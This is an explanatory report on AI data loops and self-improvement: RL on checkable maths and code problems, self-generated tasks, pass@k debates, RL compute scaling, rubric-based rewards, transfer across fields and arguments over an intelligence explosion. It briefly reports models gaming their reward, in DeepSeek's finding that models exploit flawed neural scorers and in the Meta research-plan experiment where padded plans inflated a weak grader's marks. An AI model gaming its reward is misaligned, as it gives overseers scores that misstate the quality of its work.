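Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights rewrite the same web pages, then trained models with 1 billion weights on mixtures containing up to 20% rewritten text. Text from the 8-billion model was consistently better training data than text from the 3-billion model. The 70-billion model brought no further improvement, and its clear-English versions gave worse results than those of the 8-billion model. Possible reasons include less varied output and quirks of style.

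Kotha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on text from the same three sizes of writer. Enlarging the writer from 3 billion to 8 billion weights raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, but going from 8 billion to 70 billion added only 1.2. They also trained the writer on the documents before it rewrote them, which resembles the start of a second round. The resulting text was no more useful than the original writer's. They think rewriting may be too simple a task to benefit from greater knowledge or ability.

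Bootstrapped pre-training may offer more room for improvement, because writing a new document about a related subject is harder than rephrasing an old one. Yang reports that the quality of the generated documents rose with scale. This is encouraging for the loop, but it doesn't measure the gain from a second round, in which the improved model would write the training text for its successor.

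## Repeated rounds of training on checked answers

Researchers have run the data loop for many rounds on problems whose answers a program can check, and have measured the gains. Most of these experiments use mathematics and programming problems.

### Return per round

The k in the December 2022 prediction can also describe test scores, where it is each round's gain divided by the previous round's gain. If the first round adds 10 points and k stays at 0.7, the total gain approaches 33 points, with over 90% of it coming in the first seven rounds. If k stays at 1 or more, the total gain has no limit.

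Test scores distort this measure. A score cannot exceed 100%, so a k calculated from scores must eventually fall below 1, even for a model that keeps improving. Rises from 50% to 75% and from 90% to 95% both halve the errors, but the second adds only a fifth as many points. The length of a round is also arbitrary. In some experiments a round means retraining a model from its original weights, and in others it means 15 small updates. If later rounds use more compute than earlier ones, a steady gain per round means a falling gain per unit of compute.

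### Loops with human-written problems

In the PaLM 2 loop, which used a method called ReST-EM, the model had nearly stopped improving on unseen mathematics problems by the third round. Its accuracy on the training problems still rose by about the same amount in every round, so less of what it learned was carrying over to unseen problems. The second round lowered accuracy on unseen programming problems. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, because the programming set had only 2,342 problems, about a third as many as the mathematics set.

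*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much longer loop that used standard RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. A program gives each attempt a score r, which depends on whether the final answer is right and whether the text follows the required layout. Training then makes attempts more or less likely according to their advantage, A:

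A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right layout, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If four attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, so it can learn only from questions that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

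Training lasted 10,400 updates. The model generated a new batch of 8,192 attempts to train on every 16 updates, for a total of about 650 batches and 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the accuracy of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of this rise came at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens and accuracy jumped.

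Several differences from ReST-EM could explain why this loop kept improving for so long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from wrong attempts as well as right ones. It also had far more questions (about 208,000, judging by the training settings) and went through them only 1.6 times. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score answers to reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit flaws in such networks during large-scale RL. The two loops also started from different models, so the results do not show which difference mattered most.

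The training took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). That was only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

### Loops that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own programming tasks. Each task required the model to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running the programs in Python provided the correct answers. The only example the model received was a program that returns its input unchanged.

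The same model writes and solves the tasks. For writing a task, it earns a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that solve the task, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. A task that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that are hard for the current model but still possible.

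A Qwen2.5 programming model with 7 billion weights improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its combined average was 1.8 percentage points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The benefit depended heavily on the starting model. Among the Qwen models, the average gain rose with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the 7-billion and 14-billion models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3-billion model had levelled off. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from RL on human-written problems.

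Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also removed the outside checker. They started with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. Each round has four stages:

1. The challenger trains to write questions on which the solver is unsure. Its reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when exactly half of them match, and a penalty discourages repetitive questions.
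2. The challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
3. A program keeps a question if three to seven of the answers match the most common one, and it treats that answer as correct.
4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 updates.

The table shows the results for Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests. The third column gives the share of majority answers that Google's Gemini model judged correct. The last column comes from a version in which a single model played both roles.

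| Round | Solver's score | Right majority answers | Score with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 |

The first round produced 84% of the gain reached at the peak, after round three. The second round added 0.4 points, the third added 0.7, and the fourth lowered the score by 2.6. No constant k fits these figures. The small differences between the middle rounds may be chance, since the paper elsewhere reports 49.9 for the three-round model.

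The solver's majority vote became a less reliable check as the challenger wrote harder questions. A separate check with GPT-4o gave higher accuracy for the majority answers, but that figure also fell, from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Wrong answers do not fully explain why the solver's performance eventually declined. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked in the first round, when about 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion model was still improving when 49% of its majority answers were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a form of model collapse also contributed. The vote-based loop that Wang and colleagues ran for 15 rounds peaked at a similar point.

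Even so, the generated questions were useful. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled problems after R-Zero gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on those problems alone. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but adds some human data. Its challenger works from a few human-written examples, and its solver trains on medium-difficulty problems from both human and generated collections.

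Checking formal proofs is much more reliable than taking a vote on answers. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. A language model translated human-written problems into millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, it also trained on variants of each problem before solving the original. Together with a DeepMind geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Translation errors do less damage than wrong votes do in R-Zero, because AlphaProof can still learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated problem.

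All five systems began with a model that had learned from human-written text. They differ in where the problems and the checks came from.

| System | Source of the problems | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM | People | Known answers and program tests, written by people |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Existing collections of questions | Known answers and program tests |
| Absolute Zero | The model, within task types that people designed | Python |
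| R-Zero | A second copy of the model | A vote among the model's answers |
| AlphaProof | People, with a model translating and varying the problems | Lean |

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

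Suppose that before RL, a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92% chance of solving B. Its pass@128 would be 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

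Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds. This held for several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

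To check whether the base models had simply guessed well, the team read the reasoning behind right answers to the 25 hardest school-level word problems that the base model could solve. They found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. On two AIME problems, they also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these were among the solutions it already tended to produce. Zhao, lead author of *Absolute Zero*, also co-authored this study.

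Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 consistently outperformed its own base model, however many attempts each had. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods select among those the base model already has.

Even on this view, the loop has plenty of room for improvement. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and found that the trained models' single-attempt accuracy remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. A method that made the base model's rare successes reliable could therefore greatly raise single-attempt accuracy without adding any new ability.

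The narrowing also does not always occur. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved the larger PaLM 2 model's pass@k at every k they tested. Restarting from the original model in each round and capping the number of solutions per problem may have preserved more variety, though they did not test this explanation.

NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) provides evidence that longer training can add new abilities. According to Khatri and colleagues, the team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. The model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. To keep the long run stable, the team limited how far the model could drift, reset it periodically and controlled how varied its answers were. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for only 832 steps, so the length of training may explain part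 of the disagreement.

NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL's longer training shrank after thousands of steps, and the model stopped improving or even got worse. NVIDIA proposes making more attempts at each problem during training. When Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher when both models had enough attempts at test time. They left open whether larger-scale training would change this result.

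The dispute continued in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base if developers control the order or difficulty of the problems. This is plausible because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails until training on easier problems lets it sometimes succeed.

Greater reliability can also make new tasks possible. If a task takes ten independent steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. With enough attempts, pass@k would count the task as solvable for both models, but only the more reliable one could do it in practice or produce many right answers for the next round of training. Losing rare solutions is the more serious problem for a data loop, because later rounds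 cannot learn from solutions the model no longer produces.

### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours at Meta measuring how RL gains depend on compute. In the main experiments, a model with 8 billion weights trained on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which the team set aside for testing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

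R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C.
- R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which training has brought half of the total possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

For the team's best method, ScaleRL, B was about 2. The table shows what the formula gives for that value.

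| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6% | – |
| 1/2 | 20% | 14 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 | 98% | 4 points |

If each doubling of compute counts as a round, k starts at about 2, falls to 1 around the midpoint and then drops below 0.5. A researcher who saw only the early part of such a run might expect the gains to keep growing. The formula has predicted later results well in tests. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the next 50,000.

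The ceiling for ScaleRL was 61% of attempts correct, give or take about 2 percentage points. This figure applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, which the model went through several times. In an earlier version of the method, calculating the model's output probabilities more precisely had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Such changes can raise performance beyond what more rounds of the same training would reach.

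*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most developers with limited compute never reach the flat part of the S-curve, so a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, describes their results well. Both formulas fitted the study's runs very closely. Predictions were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but less consistent for programming and planning. Within that range, the data do not show how soon a ceiling will appear.

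Under the simpler formula, progress has no limit, but further gains eventually take a great deal of compute. If every round uses the same amount of compute, the second round doubles the total, while the eleventh increases it by a tenth. The eleventh round therefore adds only 14% as many points as the second.

Companies have so far increased RL compute quickly because they started from a low level. Khatri and colleagues note that it rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL compute was 3.75% of its pre-training compute, so it could grow about 27-fold before the two were equal. Beyond that point, RL would take up most of the training budget, so further large increases would require a much bigger budget.

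The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that RL is also inefficient because it yields little information per unit of compute. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the average falls to 0.08 bits, and if one in 1,000 succeeds, it falls to 0.01. An attempt may take 10,000 tokens to produce that result.

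Pre-training provides feedback on every token. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the avoidable part of Chinchilla's loss is about 0.2 bits per token, or more than 2,000 bits for 10,000 tokens. By this rough measure, RL that gets one right-or-wrong result per 10,000 tokens provides less than a two-thousandth as much information for a similar amount of compute. The gap grows as tasks get longer, since a task that takes a million tokens may still produce only one result.

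But most of the bits in web text are irrelevant to solving a particular kind of problem, whereas the result of an attempt is directly relevant. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million results contained at most 0.7 megabytes of information about which answers were right, yet its accuracy on the AIME increased fivefold. That would be hard to explain if the model had been learning mathematics from scratch, so it supports the view that RL mostly builds on abilities from pre-training. Counting bits also leaves out what a learner gains from computation itself, as AlphaZero did from its searches.

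### The prediction of diminishing returns

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* guessed that each round would generally bring less improvement than the one before, and this has mostly held up. ReST-EM gained little after its first round on mathematics, and R-Zero and ProRL eventually stopped improving or got worse. None of these loops sustained growing gains from round to round. The S-curve allows gains to grow early in training, but they shrink later. However, the detailed evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 20 billion weights, and leading developers may have better methods than the published ones.

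The post also allowed for clever ways around diminishing returns. Longer attempts, more precise calculations and larger models all qualify, because they raised the level that RL could reach. So far, researchers have made these improvements by changing the training setup. A data loop running by itself does not make such changes, although a research loop might.

Later developments weakened one of the post's supporting arguments. Its author thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had moved from scaling up RL to scaling up language models, and took this as weak evidence that RL scaled less well. Within three years, RL had become a major part of how companies trained their leading language models.

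The author also hoped that measurements on small models could be used to predict how larger ones would improve themselves. Khatri and colleagues have achieved part of this, since they can predict the later stages of a run from its early stages. They leave to future work a formula that also covers model size, pre-training compute and the supply of training problems.

The post notes in a footnote that k depends on the environment as well as the learner. Once a player has mastered noughts and crosses, more intelligence doesn't help. Similarly, a model stops learning from a fixed set of training problems once it always solves them. A loop therefore needs a steady supply of harder problems with reliable answers. R-Zero wrote harder problems, but by the third round, Gemini judged more than half of the answers it chose by majority vote to be wrong.

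## Tasks whose answers no program can check

Outside mathematics, programming and games, a data loop has no fast, exact checker. Three tasks show what would have to replace it: a lawyer writing a brief for a court, a scientist deciding which research project to spend the next few years on, and a company looking for a drug that slows ageing.

| Task | What would show that the answer was good | How long that takes | What a program can check at once |
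|---|---|---|---|
| Legal brief | The court's decision | Months or years | Whether the cited cases exist and the quotations match |
| Choice of research project | The project's results and the use others make of them | Years | Very little |
| Drug that slows ageing | Whether people who take it stay healthy for longer | Decades | Whether the molecule is chemically possible |

The slow checks are also inexact. A good legal brief can lose because the facts favour the other side, and a well-chosen project can fail through bad luck. Transformer suggests that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects delays from experiments that must run one after another.

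Slow feedback is a serious problem for RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 650 batches of attempts, one after another. If each batch were a set of legal briefs and the courts took a year to rule on it, the same training would take about 650 years.

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by using results that already exist, such as old court decisions or the later influence of old research papers. But these records cover only what people have tried, so they don't include a ruling on an argument that a model has just invented.

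### Scoring guides and model judges

The simplest substitute for a program is a model judge, which reads an answer and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that scoring models trained on people's preferences often reward superficial features such as length and formatting. Their alternative is a scoring guide, or rubric, which lists what a good answer to one particular question should contain. The reward for an answer is:

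r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's importance.

One of their guides concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives a total dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The guide has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly to the patient's data and then recommends all 780 units at once would meet two of them, with a combined weight of 1.7, and so earn 32% of the marks despite being dangerous. The team got better results by showing the judge the whole guide and having it give an overall mark.

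They used RL to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows scores on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians.

| Source of the reward in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 23.9% |
| Model judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Guide written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
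| Guide written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Guide written by people | 34.8% |

A model could write guides as useful as human ones when given a reference answer. Without one, its guides kept about two-thirds of the advantage over a judge working alone. In a similar test, guides from another 7-billion-weight Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, so a model may not need a much stronger one to write its guides. However, a separate OpenAI model applied the guides as judge.

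GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so the trained models may have learned to produce answers that it scores highly. A second experiment partly addresses this concern because it used a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers. Training with guides for science questions raised accuracy on that test by up to 7% relative to training with a judge alone.

Guides can also help when the answer is known. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes guides that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is right. Such solutions passed the answer check in *STaR*.

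### Planning and choosing research

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta (2025) applied scoring guides to research plans. They had a model extract a research goal from each of several thousand published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan should meet. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them. Only the grader had the criteria, which made checking a plan easier than writing one.

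Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 new goals. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original's in 70% of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They considered the trained model's plans sounder and more likely to produce good results, but rated them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons.

The loss of feasibility reflects a weakness in the model's own grader. As training continued, this grader gave the plans higher marks for efficient use of money and effort, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave them lower ones. After about 120 training steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged, as the model's own grader kept raising its marks. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly.

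The team avoided most of this by using the model from step 100. A company training the best model in existence would have no stronger grader to detect the problem, and Goel and colleagues write that it would need human experts instead. Leading models also judge individual plans unreliably. The combined vote of three agreed only weakly with the experts, scoring 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such grades can still move training in the right direction when averaged over many plans.

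*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citation counts as the check. The team built about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, and used RL to train models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A pick counted as correct only if the model made it whichever paper came first. The accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, it rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics and mathematics, though by less.

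This is good evidence that a model can learn from a slow check once the results are available. But predicting citations is easier than choosing a project, because an abstract usually describes finished work, whereas a scientist has to choose before anyone knows the results. Citations also measure attention, which important work can take years to receive.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to reward another model for proposing research ideas. Three leading models preferred the new ideas to the untrained model's ideas 81.5% of the time. They still preferred the new ideas 73.0% of the time when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, so the judge's training on citations accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. Nobody carried out these ideas or the plans in the Meta experiment, and neither team tested a second round with the improved model as the grader.

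### Simulated workplaces and recorded experts

A simulated workplace is software in which a model can practise a job through RL. It might contain a copy of an accounting program, invoices to enter and a script that checks the ledger afterwards. Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) mentions start-ups such as Mechanize that build difficult exercises from real software systems.

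A simulation lets a model practise thousands of times without harming anyone, but the simulation still needs a way to score the work. A simulated law office could check that a brief met the deadline and cited real cases. To score the argument, it would need a scoring guide or a model judge, which have the weaknesses already described.

Recordings of experts at work show steps that finished documents leave out, such as how an analyst built the financial model in a spreadsheet. According to Davidson, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such models as demonstrations. An AI model can learn without a checker by copying these steps, but there is little reason to expect copying alone to produce work much better than the experts'.

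None of these methods can replace a trial of the ageing drug. A scoring guide can record what biologists already believe about promising molecules. A simulation accurate enough to do more would require knowledge of ageing that biologists do not yet have. Goel and colleagues consider faithful simulators infeasible in medicine generally.

### Whether skills transfer from checkable tasks

Developers would need these substitutes much less if training on mathematics and programming also made models better at other work. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 RL-trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the models they were trained from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields used for training and fell by 3.2 points in other fields.

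On average, the models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics tests and 5.8 on programming tests, but lost 0.3 points on legal, financial, medical and fact-checking questions. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they were trained on, so they had no gain to transfer. Outside programming, the 7-billion-weight Absolute Zero model lost 23 points, while the 14-billion-weight version gained 24.

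The team also trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 in other fields. A different starting model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other fields. In the mathematics run, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains in other fields widened as training continued, then levelled off.

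Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found better transfer in a larger model. They trained the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on mathematics alone. RL raised its average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions also raised the mathematics score, to 49.8%, but cut the other average to 21.1%.

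The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues compared models that could already follow instructions, while Huan and colleagues started with one that had only been pre-trained. More than half of that model's gain on the four tests came from conversational questions, on which it initially scored only 10%, so it may have learned to give usable answers as well as to reason better. Its score on medical questions rose by just 2.6 points.

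Other studies suggest that transfer depends on the pair of fields. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other fields improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly through their own training. The paper's explanation is that models learn a great deal about the first three fields in pre-training, and RL of almost any kind can bring that knowledge out. If so, transfer will be weakest in fields with the least written material.

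Even within one kind of task, a good method may not carry over to harder cases. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work backwards from the output of a small program to inputs that could have produced it. The model solved about 90% of problems like those in training, usually by reasoning step by step. When the programs also changed the length of the text, accuracy fell to 6%. On these harder problems, the model often abandoned step-by-step reasoning and tried possible inputs one after another until it ran out of space.

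Mixing in problems with only one possible answer restored much of the lost accuracy, even though they were no harder than the original problems and less like the ones in the final test. The failure was therefore partly due to which problems the model had practised on. Developers may be able to improve transfer by choosing those problems well, though in this case it was people who found the right mixture.

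All these studies measured transfer with questions that have fixed or easily checked answers, even in law and medicine. They give little evidence about whether RL on mathematics helps a model write a persuasive brief.

### Forethought's two slowdowns

Davidson analyzes a software intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems rapidly improve at AI research without much additional compute. He expects data to slow this loop in two ways but not to stop it from accelerating.

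The first slowdown begins when training data reaches the level of the best human work. Until then, developers can improve their data by drawing on what people already know or have made, such as by filtering out weak text, hiring better experts and building exercises from good software. Beyond that level, a model has to create demonstrations better than any it has learned from, which takes long reasoning and a lot of compute.

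Davidson replies that RL already produces some better-than-human data, and that it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. This is convincing for software, but for a legal brief it assumes what is in dispute, because judging which of two brilliant arguments is better may be as hard as writing one. He also notes that data in many areas has already come close to the best human level. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect may be small.

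The second slowdown, which he calls a paradigm tax, comes from new techniques. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. A technique an AI had just invented would have none of these, and current models learn too little from a few papers to master it. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind on their own inventions. They could generate a lot of varied text about each new technique, but this would take extra work, and models often learn less from generated text than from human text.

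Davidson argues that neither handicap prevents acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. If three successive advances that would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, and progress still speeds up. This conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If the delays grew from 50% to 150% to 300%, the advances would take 18, 20 and 20 months, and progress would not speed up. Davidson gives reasons to expect a steady handicap but no measurements.

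For the wider economy, Davidson's main reply concerns sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Today's models might need millions of examples of every job. He expects the research loop to produce a method that learns as efficiently as people do, since human brains show that this is possible. The method might be a new training algorithm, better learning from material in the model's prompt, better use of generated data or something entirely new. He acknowledges that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language-model training has become so far.

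He also distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either chess or Go, but a network that has learned chess cannot play Go. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. So a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks could still work on physical ones, even though today's models transfer poorly between tasks.

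He thinks gathering examples would be quick with such an algorithm. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens, they would produce over 300 years of experience for each job in four months. Companies might refuse to share what makes them competitive, but he expects many to accept deals in which a model trained on their data works only for them.

### The sceptics' case

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told Transformer that the shortage of data will slow the research loop itself. AI research involves designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating many projects and running enormous computing clusters. People learn much of this through experience and never write it down. Some of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet because nobody has run the relevant studies, so even a more efficient learner would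 lack the data to learn it.

Reed also doubts that recording people at work would be quick. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering an AI's questions. He thinks developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, would fail on the first attempt, and would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Many small delays like these could add several years to the process. He expects automated researchers to be particularly weak at inventing new paradigms, which Davidson's argument may require.

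Davidson's partial answer for AI research is that companies can watch their own systems fail at it and already employ the experts who could help. This does not help with chip manufacturing or law, where other organizations employ the experts and hold the records.

Peter McIntyre's experience supports Reed's view of the technology today. McIntyre says that plain recordings of experts are too unstructured for current training methods, and that developers who rush the work will "just produce slop". His firm, Trajectory Labs, already struggles to find enough specialists. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field, this shortage will become much worse.

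Generated data may not get around the problem. To create realistic practice for a hospital ward or a building site, a model has to understand how they work, and the sceptics argue that it cannot learn this without real data from those places.

They also cite self-driving cars, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have studied. Developers improved the cars through repeated practice, much as AlphaZero improved at chess. AlphaZero needed hours, but the cars have taken decades because safety and practical limits restrict how quickly developers can use one round of driving to improve the next.

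Supporters instead argue from driving that much better learning must be possible, because a teenager learns in about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's cars needed. That figure understates what a person needs, since the teenager already has years of experience moving around in the physical world. The history of self-driving cars is strong evidence about the learning methods developers have used so far, but weaker evidence about methods they might discover.

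### What would settle the disagreement

Davidson says that how long it takes to automate AI research depends on how well RL generalises as developers scale it up. To measure this, researchers would need a series of increasingly capable models trained mainly on mathematics, programming and other checkable tasks. They would give each model a job it had not practised and count how many expert demonstrations it needed to match a competent professional. None of the transfer studies above measured this.

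If the number fell steeply from one model to the next, in fields as different as law, nursing and chip manufacturing, the sceptics' main objection would be much weaker. If it stayed high while scores in mathematics kept rising, developers would have to gather data field by field, as Patel expects. The test would also have to check the models' work in a way they had not trained against. For legal briefs, experienced lawyers could compare the arguments without knowing which ones a model wrote.

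## Whether compute is the input that limits progress

The limiting input is the one whose increase would speed up AI progress most, given the present amounts of the others. Inputs such as compute and data come in different units, so economists compare them by elasticity. The elasticity of progress with respect to compute is the percentage by which progress speeds up when compute grows by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. Compute is the limiting input if its elasticity is higher than those of human-written data, expert work and research labour.

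If extra compute improves AI models, its elasticity is above zero, but the elasticity of data could still be higher. Elasticities also change as inputs grow, and the claim is about a future where compute has grown enormously while the supply of human data has barely changed. Whether compute would still be the limiting input then depends on how well it can replace human data.

### How well compute replaces data

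A standard production function makes this precise. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is the output, in this case AI progress.
- C is compute and D is human data, each as a multiple of today's amount.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can replace the other. Below 1, the inputs are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(C × D).

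Suppose compute rises tenfold and human data stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. More compute shrinks the 0.05 towards zero, so output never exceeds 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and Y = (½√10 + ½)², or about 4.3.

| Compute, with human data fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
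| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

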